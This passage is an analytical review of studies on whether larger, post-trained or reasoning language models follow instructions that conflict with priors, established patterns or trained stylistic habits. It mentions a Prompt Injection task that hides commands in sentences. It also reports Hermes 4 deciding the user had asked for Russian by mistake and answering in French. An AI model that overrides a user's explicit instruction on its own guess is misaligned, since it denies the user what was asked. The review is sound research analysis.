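| | Example with reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Original | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | One added example | 2.7 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 24.4 |
| | Example with reasoning | 1.8 | 87.1 | 42.0 | 52.2 |

Wei and colleagues attribute the U-shapes to medium-sized models doing an easier distractor task, such as reciting the quote in Memo Trap, instead of the real one. If they are right, small models should score near chance, because they can do neither task.

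This fits Memo Trap, where the smallest model scored near 50%. It fits the other three tasks less well. The smallest model scored well above chance on Resisting Correction (92.6%) and Redefine (71.5%), but only 4.8% on Pattern Match Suppression. The model of two pulls can fit any starting point, which makes it harder to refute unless someone measures the pulls separately.

The distractor and prior explanations overlap on these tasks, since the distractor is usually whatever the prior favours. They differ mainly in what they imply for larger models. A sufficiently capable model should learn to ignore a distractor, but recovery from a strong prior depends on the instruction's influence growing faster than the prior's, and McKenzie and colleagues consider that outcome hard to predict.

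Four tasks still showed inverse scaling. Three of them, Redefine, Pattern Match Suppression and Prompt Injection (which hides commands in sentences), require the model to follow an instruction despite a competing pull. The fourth, Into the Unknown, asks which new piece of information would help answer a question. Resisting Correction and Memo Trap also set an instruction against a competing pull, and they count as U-shaped only because accuracy rose somewhat after its initial fall. The largest PaLM model did worse than the smallest on all five tasks with a competing pull. On the other six, it did better on three and worse on three.

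The smallest PaLM model is a poor reference point, however. Google trained it on 40 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion for the other three, so its training used less than a hundredth of the compute of the 8-billion-parameter model. On Resisting Correction, accuracy fell only between these two models, then rose with size from 72.8% to 82.7% across the three trained on the same amount of text. Redefine was the only task on which accuracy fell steadily across those three.

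Adding one example removed the inverse scaling from all four tasks that still showed it. On Redefine, the largest model improved from 44.1% to 69.1%, and the curve became flat. The choice of example could matter a great deal. On Pattern Match Suppression, the largest model scored 24.4% when each item came with a different, randomly chosen example, but only 0.2% when every item came with the same one.

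An example with written reasoning helped the larger models much more on Memo Trap and reversed the ranking. The largest model rose from 40.2% to 82.5%, while the smallest fell from 54.6% to 4.5%. Wei and colleagues attribute the smallest model's low scores to its limited ability to reason in steps. The scoring also changed, because the models now had to write an exactly matching answer and could no longer get 50% by guessing between two options. Still, the larger models evidently could follow the instruction, although they had failed to do so when they had to answer immediately.

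With reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 87.1% on Pattern Match Suppression, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored 52.2%. Wei and colleagues say that accuracy on this task rises with scale once the models reason, but their figures do not show that. On Redefine, the largest model scored 71.4% with reasoning, almost the same as the smallest model scored without it.

Adding examples helped less reliably in the original contest. With up to 72 examples, Anthropic's pretrained models did better on Memo Trap at every size, but the larger ones still did worse than the smaller ones. The same was true of Gopher on Redefine. On Resisting Correction, accuracy improved as the organisers added examples, then fell when they added the most.

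Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning had mixed effects on newer models' accuracy in tasks with a strong prior. All three reasoning models they tested improved on Resisting Correction. Claude Sonnet 4 also improved on Pattern Match Suppression but got worse on Memo Trap. These tests varied the length of reasoning within each model, so they do not show whether larger current models still have more trouble than smaller ones.

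### Reversing the labels

Swapping the labels in a classification task is a more systematic way to set an instruction against a learned expectation. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) told models which word to output for each category in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*. For a positive film review, a natural instruction might ask for "positive", a neutral one for "foo", and an unnatural one for "negative". The task stays the same, so a drop in accuracy shows how much the label matters.

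The study tested four families of instruction-tuned models on nine datasets. Larger models generally did better with natural and neutral labels, and the strongest did about equally well with both. With reversed labels, the effect of scale varied by family. Accuracy rose with size for OpenAI's models and Vicuna, fell for OPT-IML, and first fell and then rose for Flan-T5. Every OPT-IML and Flan-T5 model scored well below 50% with these labels.

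The larger models succeeded with neutral labels such as "foo", which have no established connection with film reviews. This shows that they could map categories onto new words, so their trouble with reversed labels came from the conflict with the labels' usual meanings.

When the instruction swapped the actual names of the categories, GPT-4 and ChatGPT averaged only about 50%, but their results varied widely by task. Both handled the swap well on sentiment, where GPT-4 lost 5 percentage points on the film reviews and ChatGPT gained 1. On SICK, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, ChatGPT lost 96 points and GPT-4 lost 99 when the instruction swapped "entailment" and "contradiction". GPT-4 was therefore giving the ordinary label almost every time. Li and colleagues suggest that sentence inference requires more reasoning, which makes the added reversal harder.

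GPT-4, the stronger model, sometimes complied less than ChatGPT. It beat ChatGPT by more than 10 points on three of the nine datasets with natural labels. With unnatural (swapped) labels, it did worse than ChatGPT on two of those three but led by 53 points on the third. Each combination of dataset and label set had only 100 examples, so small differences mean little. Asking the models to think step by step raised both models' accuracy above 50% on the swapped labels, mostly by improving their results on inference. Even then, GPT-4 remained 24.3 points below its accuracy with natural labels, a larger gap than ChatGPT's 16.8.

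Another experiment from the same year seems to contradict the prize results. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) report that larger models are better at overriding their priors. The prompt contained 16 examples of each category with the labels swapped, and the model had to infer the rule because no instruction stated it. Small models kept giving the usual labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 agreed with the true labels 90.3% of the time after normal examples and 22.5% after swapped ones, so it followed the new rule in about three-quarters of cases.

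The number of examples probably explains part of the conflict. A prompt with 32 consistent examples gives far more evidence of what the user wants than a single line about ending a quote in "heavy". Larger models also learn more from examples. When Jerry Wei and colleagues used unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar", adding examples improved the larger models more than the smaller ones. A long list of examples therefore increases the instruction pull most in the models that learn best from it. The PaLM results fit this account, since a single example was enough to flatten the curve for Redefine.

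The strength of the small models' priors matters too. Even a small model associates praise with the word "positive", so on sentiment it has a strong prior to overcome and little ability to infer the reversed rule. But it may not have memorised a particular proverb, in which case it has nothing to override. Small models should therefore do relatively well when the conflicting knowledge is rare or hard to learn, and badly when it is common. Neither study varied how familiar the conflicting knowledge was while keeping the instruction fixed, so this remains a hypothesis.

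Post-training also affects the result. Google's PaLM models could follow swapped labels to some extent, agreeing with the true labels as little as 31% of the time. Their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM, agreed with the true labels at least about half the time, even when every example had its labels swapped. Instruction tuning does not always have this effect, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and followed swapped labels well. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to train models on tasks in which arbitrary symbols replace the labels. This made models of every size tested much better at following swapped labels, although the training included no swapped labels.

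Small models still struggle with swapped labels in examples. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), their predictions matched the swapped labels about 52% of the time on two sentiment datasets, roughly what guessing would give. The researchers also emphasise a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but that number is uninformative because it counts predictions that match both the true label and the swapped one, which is impossible with only two labels.

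The clearest evidence from current models favours the larger ones. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) tested five Qwen3.5 models with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters, which it describes as sharing an architecture and a post-training recipe and differing mainly in size. The models were told to choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, give the opposite sentiment, or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Farajidizaji and Raina measured how often each model still gave the normal answer when told not to, counting only items it had got right under normal instructions.

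| Model size | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 79.8% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2B | 92.1% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4B | 36.1% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9B | 20.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27B | 0.5% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

These are failure rates, so lower is better. Guessing would produce the normal answer 25% of the time on a four-option question and 50% of the time on sentiment. Compared with guessing, the 9-billion-parameter model's results on science questions and film reviews are unimpressive, while the 27-billion-parameter model was clearly following the instruction. The measure also makes small models look better than they are on arithmetic, because any wrong number counts as a departure from the normal answer, even if it is not double the correct one.

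The trend has exceptions. On all three multiple-choice datasets, the failure rate rose between the 0.8- and 2-billion-parameter models before it fell, so compliance followed a small U-shape. On film reviews, the failure rate rose between 4 and 9 billion parameters, but results for these two models varied so much across the three versions of the instruction that the increase may not be meaningful. On MultiArith, the largest model reverted to the normal answer more than three times as often as the next largest. This isn't good evidence that compliance generally declines in the largest model, because MultiArith has only 180 problems and the same model kept a low failure rate on the other two arithmetic datasets.

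These results make it unlikely that larger models generally have more trouble overriding their priors. The instructions were direct, and the models were post-trained and answered without long reasoning. But reversing a familiar task differs from changing a memorised phrase, and a comparable test of the Qwen3.5 series on Memo Trap would show whether inverse scaling persists there.

### Instructions against an established pattern

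A prompt can also create an expectation. If the assistant has answered every question in a conversation in French, its next answer is likely to be in French too, whatever the original instruction was. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) measured how long models keep following instructions that conflict with such a pattern.

Each test began with an instruction for the whole conversation, such as to translate every question into Russian. The researchers then inserted between 1 and 50 prewritten assistant answers that did something else, such as translating into French, and asked one more question. They tested 13 models on five instructions that required a fixed output and eight that set a task. In one fixed-output test, the instruction was to answer every question with "USA", but the inserted answers were all "EU". The tasks included translating, writing code in a given language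 and adopting a persona.

When an instruction called for a fixed output, nearly every model followed it after one contrary answer, but only six of the 13 followed it more than half the time after three. Averaged over all lengths, models followed fixed-output instructions 27% of the time and task instructions 43% of the time. On fixed outputs, Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction 99% of the time, while Qwen3 235B did so 1% of the time.

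Camassa and Shiller conclude that capability predicts how well a model holds to task instructions, but not how well it holds to fixed-output instructions. For the latter, they found no significant correlation with either of two benchmarks. The evidence for a link with task instructions is weak, with correlations of 0.55 for IFBench (p = 0.052) and 0.35 for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (p = 0.24). GPQA is the better measure of general capability because IFBench tests instruction-following. With only 13 models, a correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.76.

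Comparing models within a family avoids some of the differences between developers. The study included three such pairs.

| Model | Followed fixed-output instructions | Followed task instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 38% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 42% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |

The smaller Gemma model held to fixed-output instructions more than three times as often as the larger one. Their 95% confidence intervals, 16–35% and 1–15%, do not quite overlap. This is a promising candidate for a real exception, because both models followed the instructions when there was little pressure against them. But the evidence comes from only one pair of models and five instructions, and the larger model did slightly better on tasks. The smaller Qwen3 model also had higher averages than the larger one,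 but the two models' confidence intervals overlap. The stronger Claude model did better on both.

Fixed outputs may be harder to maintain because the contrary answers are all identical. To test this, Camassa and Shiller gave three of the models two more instructions. When the models had to classify each question with a single word, they abandoned the instruction about as easily as with fixed outputs, even though they had to read the question. When they had to write a few sentences of random facts, they kept to the instruction at least as well as they did on tasks. Variety in the answers therefore seems to matter more than whether the model has to read the question. Camassa and Shiller suggest that repeated answers strongly activate the parts of a model that copy earlier text, though they did not examine the models' internals. If larger models copy repeated text more readily, that could also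 explain the Gemma result and the failures on Pattern Match Suppression.

Models also kept following the instruction longer when it told them to output "The earth is round" or "I love being helpful" than when it told them to output the opposite. The difference averaged 12 percentage points, but it was 28 for Sonnet and 81 for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed the agreeable instructions 87% of the time and the disagreeable ones 6% of the time. When the instruction is disagreeable, the pattern and the model's training both work against it.

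Following the pattern can reflect a judgement about what the user wants. A user who receives many French translations without complaint might be happy with them. In one test, Hermes 4 70B reasoned this way, concluded that the user had probably asked for Russian by mistake, and answered in French. In another test, the same model noticed the conflict, decided to answer "USA" and then answered "EU". Better judgement about what the user wanted would not have prevented that error, because the model had already reached the right conclusion.

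The models did much better when allowed to reason. On fixed outputs, Hermes 4 went from 2% to 68% and GPT-5.2 from 17% to 64%. As on Memo Trap with PaLM, much of the difficulty seems to come from having to answer immediately, which favours the most familiar continuation.

Differences in post-training also had large effects, even among models of the same size. Llama 3.3 and Llama 3.1 both have 70 billion parameters, but after 50 contrary answers, Llama 3.3 followed fixed-output instructions 95% of the time and Llama 3.1 followed them 49% of the time. Camassa and Shiller also tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an openly documented model, at three stages of its post-training. After training on example responses, it followed task instructions 4% of the time. Training on preferences between pairs of responses raised this to 22%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards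 did not raise it further.

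## Habits that post-training adds

Post-training can add habits that an instruction has to overcome. It tends to make answers long, orderly, carefully qualified and free of errors, so a user who wants something else is working against both pretraining and post-training. In the inverse scaling contest, for example, models with extra training on human preferences lost accuracy more steeply at copying typos than models without it.

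If these habits grew stronger as models became more capable, weaker models would have an advantage in following constraints. There is good evidence that the habits exist, but much less that they are stronger in more capable models.

### How rewards narrow a model's style

The example responses used in instruction tuning usually follow one standard of quality. Drawing on their work with annotation teams, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe this standard in *Inverse IFEval*: advice comes in bullet points, code has comments, and answers are correct and well spelled. A model trained on these examples learns the form along with the content. Few examples ask for an unbroken paragraph or three deliberate typos, so the model gets little practice at departing from it.

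Reinforcement learning from human feedback can narrow the range further by rewarding whichever form raters like slightly better. Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The ideal result of this trade-off has a simple formula. For two ways of answering the same question, A and B,

log-odds of A over B after training = log-odds before training + (reward of A − reward of B) ÷ β,

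where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer in bullet points or in prose, the reward for bullet points is 0.5 higher, and β is 0.1. The log-odds rise from 0 to 5, so the model now uses bullet points 99.3% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the formula, but they show how a mild preference among raters can become a near-universal habit.

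If post-training rewards bullet points, an instruction to avoid them has to overcome that added habit as well as the prior from pretraining. However, rewards can also strengthen the instruction's effect. If the prompt forbids bullet points and raters mark down responses that use them, responses without them earn more reward. Habits should therefore cause the most trouble where few training prompts ask for anything different, or where raters overlook violations.

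Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, cites earlier work in which reward models favoured longer responses because raters confused length with quality. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, argues that raters also favour structured prose because many of them are technical workers, but offers no data on the raters.

Post-training can evidently weaken a model's habit of adding structure as well as strengthen it, depending on the developer's choices. Freeburg had Llama 3.1 8B write ten essays before and after its post-training. The untuned model's essays contained 28 headings, bullet points and other features of Markdown, a simple system for formatting text, while the tuned model's contained five.

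### Asking for what training discourages

Zhang and colleagues built Inverse IFEval by listing common conventions in training data and writing instructions that go against them. The benchmark's 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, cover 23 domains and eight types of instruction.

| Type | Questions | Example of what the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Code without comments | 198 | Write a database command with no comments |
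| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | Answer ten easy questions and get only five right |
| Instructional induction | 154 | Notice that a familiar-looking puzzle asks something much simpler |
| Mid-turn modification | 108 | Follow only the last of several requests that cancel one another |
| Counterfactual answering | 108 | Answer from a passage that names H. G. Wells as the author of *The Hound of the Baskervilles* |
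| Question correction | 90 | Point out that every option in a multiple-choice question is wrong |
| Intentional textual flaws | 86 | Put one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 82 | Give ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraph breaks |

Question correction and instructional induction test whether the model notices something odd about the question, rather than whether it follows constraints, since the user has not said how to answer. The overall score therefore mixes how well a model complies with how well it spots trick questions.

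Language models judge the responses. Their scores matched experts' 98% of the time after Zhang and colleagues chose a suitable judge and prompt for each type. OpenAI's o3 came first in both languages. It scored 75.7 out of 100 in English, followed by o3-mini (74.7), GPT-5 (73.7) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (70.6). The table gives English scores for two model families on the types closest to style constraints. The Instruct versions of Qwen3 answer directly, while the Thinking versions reason first.

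| Model | Overall | Textual flaws | Code without comments | Unusual formatting | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 30 | 14 | 76 | 16 | 14 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 40 | 36 | 85 | 22 | 22 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 49 | 47 | 76 | 31 | 57 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 54 | 57 | 80 | 58 | 58 |
| o3-mini | 75 | 79 | 86 | 62 | 94 |
| o3 | 76 | 88 | 83 | 68 | 79 |

The larger Qwen3 model did better in every column, both with and without reasoning. The smaller Thinking model led on three of the four types not shown here, but in Chinese it led on only one of those three, by less than a point. The benchmark was designed to expose post-training habits, so it should have shown larger models doing worse if those habits made them harder to instruct.

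The best candidate for an exception is o3-mini, which gave deliberately wrong answers more reliably than o3. It led by 15 points in English, too large a gap to be sampling error on 93 questions, but by only 5 points in Chinese. Another small model, o4-mini, scored about 57 on this type of question in both languages, so small size does not seem to explain the lead.

The ranking differs considerably from the one on IFEval, which tests ordinary constraints, although o3 came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro second on both. The models that fell were mostly those that answered without reasoning. Qwen3 235B Instruct fell from fifth on IFEval to 13th according to the paper's chart, or 15th according to its text, and Kimi K2 fell from eighth to 12th. Claude Opus 4 rose from fifth to third with reasoning turned on and fell from seventh to tenth with it turned off. GPT-OSS-120B fell from fourth to ninth even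 though it is a reasoning model.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to post-training, but they did not test any models without it. Pretraining could explain some of the results just as well, because most text on the internet is correctly spelled and most printed answers are meant to be right. The low scores of the Qwen3 Instruct models do not show that post-training is the cause either, since the Thinking models also had post-training and did much better.

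*Inverse IFEval* (2025), a preprint of the same work, includes some failures that have little to do with habit. Claude Opus 4 put four typos in a sentence that should have had three, which suggests trouble with counting rather than reluctance to misspell. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a numbered list when told not to use "bullet point format". The judge counted this as a failure, though some users would accept it.

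The preprint also reports scores for the best of 32 attempts at each question. Four of the five models tested scored close to 90 or higher, so they could apparently produce the unusual forms but often didn't. This method inflates scores, however, because each attempt gives the judge another chance to pass a bad response by mistake. If a judge wrongly passed 1% of bad responses, independently each time, 27% of questions would get at least one false pass in 32 attempts.

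### ChatGPT's dashes

Many users noticed that ChatGPT used em dashes, the long dashes that set off part of a sentence, throughout its writing and kept using them after they told it to stop.

Freeburg measured em dash use in early 2026 by having twelve models write essays of about 1,000 words. For comparison, eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 em dashes per 1,000 words, ranging from 0.3 to 17.1. Four of the models also wrote essays when told to avoid Markdown, and again when told to avoid both Markdown and em dashes.

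| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words, no restriction | Markdown banned | Markdown and em dashes banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 3.9 |

Only the last column measures compliance, because a ban on Markdown does not mention dashes. When dashes were explicitly banned, GPT-4.1 still used a third as many as usual, and half as many in essays of 5,000 words.

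On 14 November 2025, between the releases of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would now obey a ban on em dashes in users' custom instructions. In a post that Digital Trends quotes, he wrote that "it finally does what it's supposed to do!" In its own post, which appears in Heise's *Sam Altman: ChatGPT uses fewer em dashes*, OpenAI said only that ChatGPT was "better at not using em dashes". Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* connects the change to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had promoted as better at following instructions. The default style had not changed, and some users replied to Altman with examples of ChatGPT still using dashes despite the instruction.

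Freeburg's results suggest that the problem was largely solved by the time of GPT-5.4, which used no em dashes when told not to. They don't directly test Altman's claim, because Freeburg put the ban in the prompt rather than in ChatGPT's custom instructions. GPT-5.4 also rarely used em dashes even without a ban. Claude Opus 4.6 is better evidence of control, because it used them often by default and stopped completely when told to.

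The source of the habit is less certain. Freeburg proposes that models learn from Markdown to use dashes as boundaries between ideas, and that post-training then strengthens or weakens the tendency. The only direct comparison again comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which used four em dashes in about 8,200 words before post-training and none in about 9,200 words afterwards. OpenAI has not released an untuned GPT-4.1, so nobody outside the company can check whether post-training caused that model's much heavier use of em dashes.

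### Obeying at the cost of a good answer

A habit can also affect a model that obeys a restriction. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave models 40 ordinary requests, such as comparing renewable and non-renewable energy. Each request came with a small restriction, such as a ban on commas, bullet points or the word "the". Another model then compared each response with one written without the restriction.

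The tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B followed most of the restrictions at least 92% of the time. But banning commas cut its average response from 685 tokens to 297, and the judge rated these responses 27% less comprehensive. The same ban lowered comprehensiveness ratings by 61% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 19% for Mistral 7B. Banning "the", a word that has nothing to do with layout, lowered them by 23% for Llama, 42% for Qwen and 19% for Mistral.

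Untuned versions of the same models lost much less, and the untuned Qwen model improved slightly. The table shows averages over all eight restrictions, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Change in comprehensiveness, untuned | Change, tuned | Unrestricted response preferred, untuned | Preferred, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +7.1% | −48.1% | 45% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −7.5% | −25.9% | 55% | 97.5% |
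| Mistral 7B | −11.2% | −17.4% | 59% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | −31.0% | not tested | 99.1% |

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes a model's helpfulness depend on a few templates, and that the model gives a minimal answer when it can't use them. The two versions differ strikingly for Qwen and clearly for Llama, but by only 6 points for Mistral.

The untuned models also had less room to decline. Qwen's untuned version averaged about 155 words with or without a restriction. A model that ignores a ban on commas will also show no loss from it, so the comparison is fair only if the untuned models followed the restrictions about as often as the tuned ones. The compliance figures above come from a tuned model, so they don't show whether this was the case.

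The tuned models kept more of the original length when they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer to fit the restriction than when the restriction was in the original prompt. The share rose from 49% to 96% for Llama, from 52% to 91% for Mistral and from 13% to 59% for Qwen. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues take this as evidence that the models can follow a restriction well but plan badly under it. However, only the rewriting prompt told the models to stay comprehensive, which may explain some of the recovery. The models may also have taken a ban on commas as a sign that the user wanted something simple, or kept their answers short because every extra sentence is another chance to break the rule.

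To look for signs of planning, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict the length of a response from the language model's internal state just before it began to write. Its predictions explained between 51% and 93% of the variation in length for the tuned models, but were worse than always guessing the average for the untuned models. This is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because the restriction is part of the prompt and the internal state will reflect it. In the tuned models, the restriction strongly predicts length. In the untuned models, there was almost no difference in length to predict.

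The experiment can't show whether larger models are affected more, because all the open models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4o-mini. Its results show that compliance scores can hide a serious drop in quality, since a program that only checks for commas would give Llama's shortened answers nearly full marks. Even a judge that scored Llama's responses one at a time measured an average loss of only 3.5%, compared with 23.4% when it saw both versions side by side.

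### Long answers as a costly default

Shorter answers are not always worse. Hakim tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with at least 70 billion. Hakim then gave these 115 problems to three small and four large models, using three prompts: the original, one that asked for a brief answer, and one that asked for the answer alone.

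| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief answer | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

Asking for brevity raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points and cut the gap with small models by two-thirds. Hakim suggests that large models write too much by default and introduce errors as they elaborate, perhaps because they learned raters' preference for length more thoroughly than small models did.

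This would be a harmful default rather than disobedience. When told to be brief, the large models cut their responses by 60%, compared with 15% for the small ones. They still did not follow the instruction perfectly. Their median brief response was 78 tokens, or about 60 words, although the prompts set limits of 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading questions, and allowed one sentence of explanation for multiple choice. Even when asked for the answer alone, they produced a median of 57 tokens.

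The size of the improvement is doubtful because Hakim selected the 115 problems for the large models' poor results. Unusually poor results are partly bad luck, so a second attempt tends to be closer to normal, an effect called regression to the mean. Here, luck means the accidents of wording that lead a particular model to miss a particular problem. The models always chose the most probable next token, so repeating the original prompt should reproduce the same answers. Any new prompt could correct some of them, whether or not it asks for brevity.

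Luck alone could easily produce 115 such problems. On problems Hakim classes as normal, small models averaged 68.2% and large ones 78.7%. Suppose each model had its group's average chance of solving any problem, and the models made their mistakes independently. With Hakim's stated counts of 10 small and 11 large models, the small ones would then lead by more than 5 points, the study's threshold, on about a fifth of the 1,485 problems, or roughly 300. The true number should be lower, because many problems are easy or hard for every model. But luck may play a larger role than this calculation assumes, since the study's list of models contains only four with at least 70 billion parameters.

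The small models' results give a rough estimate of how much of the large models' recovery was regression to the mean. If the selection made the small models look too good and the large ones too bad, a new prompt should move both groups towards their normal averages. The small models fell from 84.4% to 81.3%, 19% of the way to their normal 68.2%. The large models had been 38.5 points below their normal average, so the same proportional shift would account for about 7 of the 26.3 points they recovered.

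The true share of the improvement due to luck could be much larger. The brief prompt may have helped the small models too, hiding some of their decline. Hakim also chose the large models for this test partly because they showed the effect strongly, which would make their starting score even less representative. Full regression to the mean would have raised that score by 38.5 points, so luck could in principle account for the whole improvement.

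The answer format may matter even more. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the original prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer:", with no instruction to give a letter, but the scoring program marked a response wrong if it couldn't find one. Both new prompts included that instruction. A large model that gave the right answer in words could therefore fail with the original prompt and pass with the others, without any change in its reasoning. This could explain the gap only if the small models gave letters more often than the large ones under the original prompt, which is plausible but untested.

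The results for individual benchmarks fit this explanation. The multiple-choice benchmarks supplied 68 of the 115 problems but about 92% of the total reduction in the gap. On BoolQ, a set of reading questions whose original prompt already asked for "Yes" or "No", the gap rose slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. BoolQ was also the only benchmark on which responses to the selected problems were significantly longer than responses to normal ones. If excessive length were the main cause, BoolQ should have been one of the benchmarks where brevity helped most.

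The best remaining evidence for Hakim's explanation comes from 13 mathematics problems, on which a 13.1-point lead for the small models became a 7.7-point lead for the large ones. Multiple-choice letters can't explain this result, but regression to the mean could, and so could the 512-token limit, which may have cut off some long solutions before the answer. On the other benchmarks, a prompt that asked for a letter but set no limit on length would be a better test.

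Even if brevity helps, post-training may not be the reason the large models needed it. Hakim lists one of the four, DeepSeek-67B, as an untuned model, so raters' preferences can't have made it verbose. The benefit may also be limited to easy problems. Luu tested "caveman" prompts, which ask for extremely terse output, and found that the large gains others had claimed disappeared on problems that take more than a few tokens to work through.

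### Imitating human writers

Post-training also seems to make it harder for models to write like ordinary people. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) compared people's social media posts with models' imitations. Untuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Apertus 8B produced more human-like text than the tuned versions. Llama 3.1 70B did no better than smaller models, and sometimes did worse.

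This looks like a case of a weaker model meeting a style requirement better, but the evidence is limited. The result for size depends on a single large model, and some of the smaller models it was compared with were untuned, so the comparison mixes size with post-training. A user would also want the text to keep its intended meaning, and the study found a trade-off between that and sounding human. A model that changes the message hasn't done what the user asked, even if the text sounds natural.

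Further training can change the default style. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), models including GPT-4o wrote tweets that were longer and more repetitive than people's, with too many hashtags and hardly any links or mentions of other users. After more training on real posts, the models came closer to human writing on almost every feature measured. *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025) retrained three tuned models to sound more conversational. Voters judged the retrained versions' responses more human-like than the official versions' about 90% of the time for Llama and Qwen and 80% of the time for Mistral. The official versions often inserted disclaimers about being a language model.

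These experiments show that developers can replace a habit, but not that the retrained models are easier to instruct. A model retrained to sound casual may do worse when a user asks for a formal report.

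## Reasoning training and long reasoning

Training a model to reason could make it harder to control in two ways. The training, which often rewards only correct answers, might make the model less responsive to constraints, or the long reasoning trace might interfere with following them each time the model answers.

The best evidence for the effect of reasoning training comes from one 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. The effect of long reasoning is small in the cleanest measurements. Switching reasoning on in a finished model changed its IFEval score by less than four points, up or down, although it changed which constraints the model broke.

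### Mathematics problems with constraints

Fu and colleagues built MathIF to test reasoning models on the kind of task they are trained for. Its 420 problems range from primary-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. A third have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three. The constraints come from a set of 15 that a program can check, such as answering in Chinese, using no capital letters or ending with a given phrase.

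None of the 23 reasoning models followed the constraints reliably. The best, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint in about half the prompts (a hard accuracy of 50.71%). Fu and colleagues conclude that models that reason better often comply less.

Across the 23 models, the correlation between solving the problems without constraints and hard accuracy is about 0.77, so the models that were better at maths generally complied more. The models differ in many ways besides reasoning ability, so this correlation is weak evidence about causes. But it should be far lower if better reasoning usually caused a large drop in compliance.

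Fu and colleagues also point out that four of the weaker models seldom solved a problem and met its constraints in the same response. They would do both about this rarely if solving and complying were unrelated. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, solved 32% of the constrained problems and met all the constraints in 28%. If the two were unrelated, it would do both in 9% of cases, solve without complying in 23% and comply without solving in 19%.

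The evidence that constraints interfere with reasoning is stronger. When constraints were added, 21 of the 23 models solved a smaller share of the problems, with Qwen3-14B falling from 71.43% to 64.29%. This shows that complying can make a problem harder, but not that good reasoning makes a model less compliant.

### Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B

On MathIF, Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-32B by 6.9 points, an apparent exception to the rule that larger models comply better. The table compares the Qwen3 models on MathIF and IFEval. The IFEval results come from *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), which tested five of the models with reasoning off and on. All figures are percentages.

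| Model | MathIF, hard accuracy | MathIF, problems solved | IFEval, reasoning off | IFEval, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.86 | 32.14 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.24 | 51.19 | 62.48 | 58.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.05 | 58.57 | 73.01 | 70.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.86 | 66.43 | 75.05 | 73.75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.71 | 64.29 | 76.52 | 75.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.81 | 70.00 | 76.16 | 73.94 |

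On MathIF, the 14-billion-parameter model met every constraint in 213 prompts and the 32-billion-parameter model in 184. A simple test of the difference divides it by its standard error:

z = (0.507 − 0.438) ÷ √[0.473 × 0.527 × (1/420 + 1/420)] ≈ 2.0

Here 0.473 is the two models' combined share of successes. The p-value is about 0.045, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. But six model sizes form 15 pairs, and nobody had predicted that this pair would be out of order. A standard correction for 15 comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.003.

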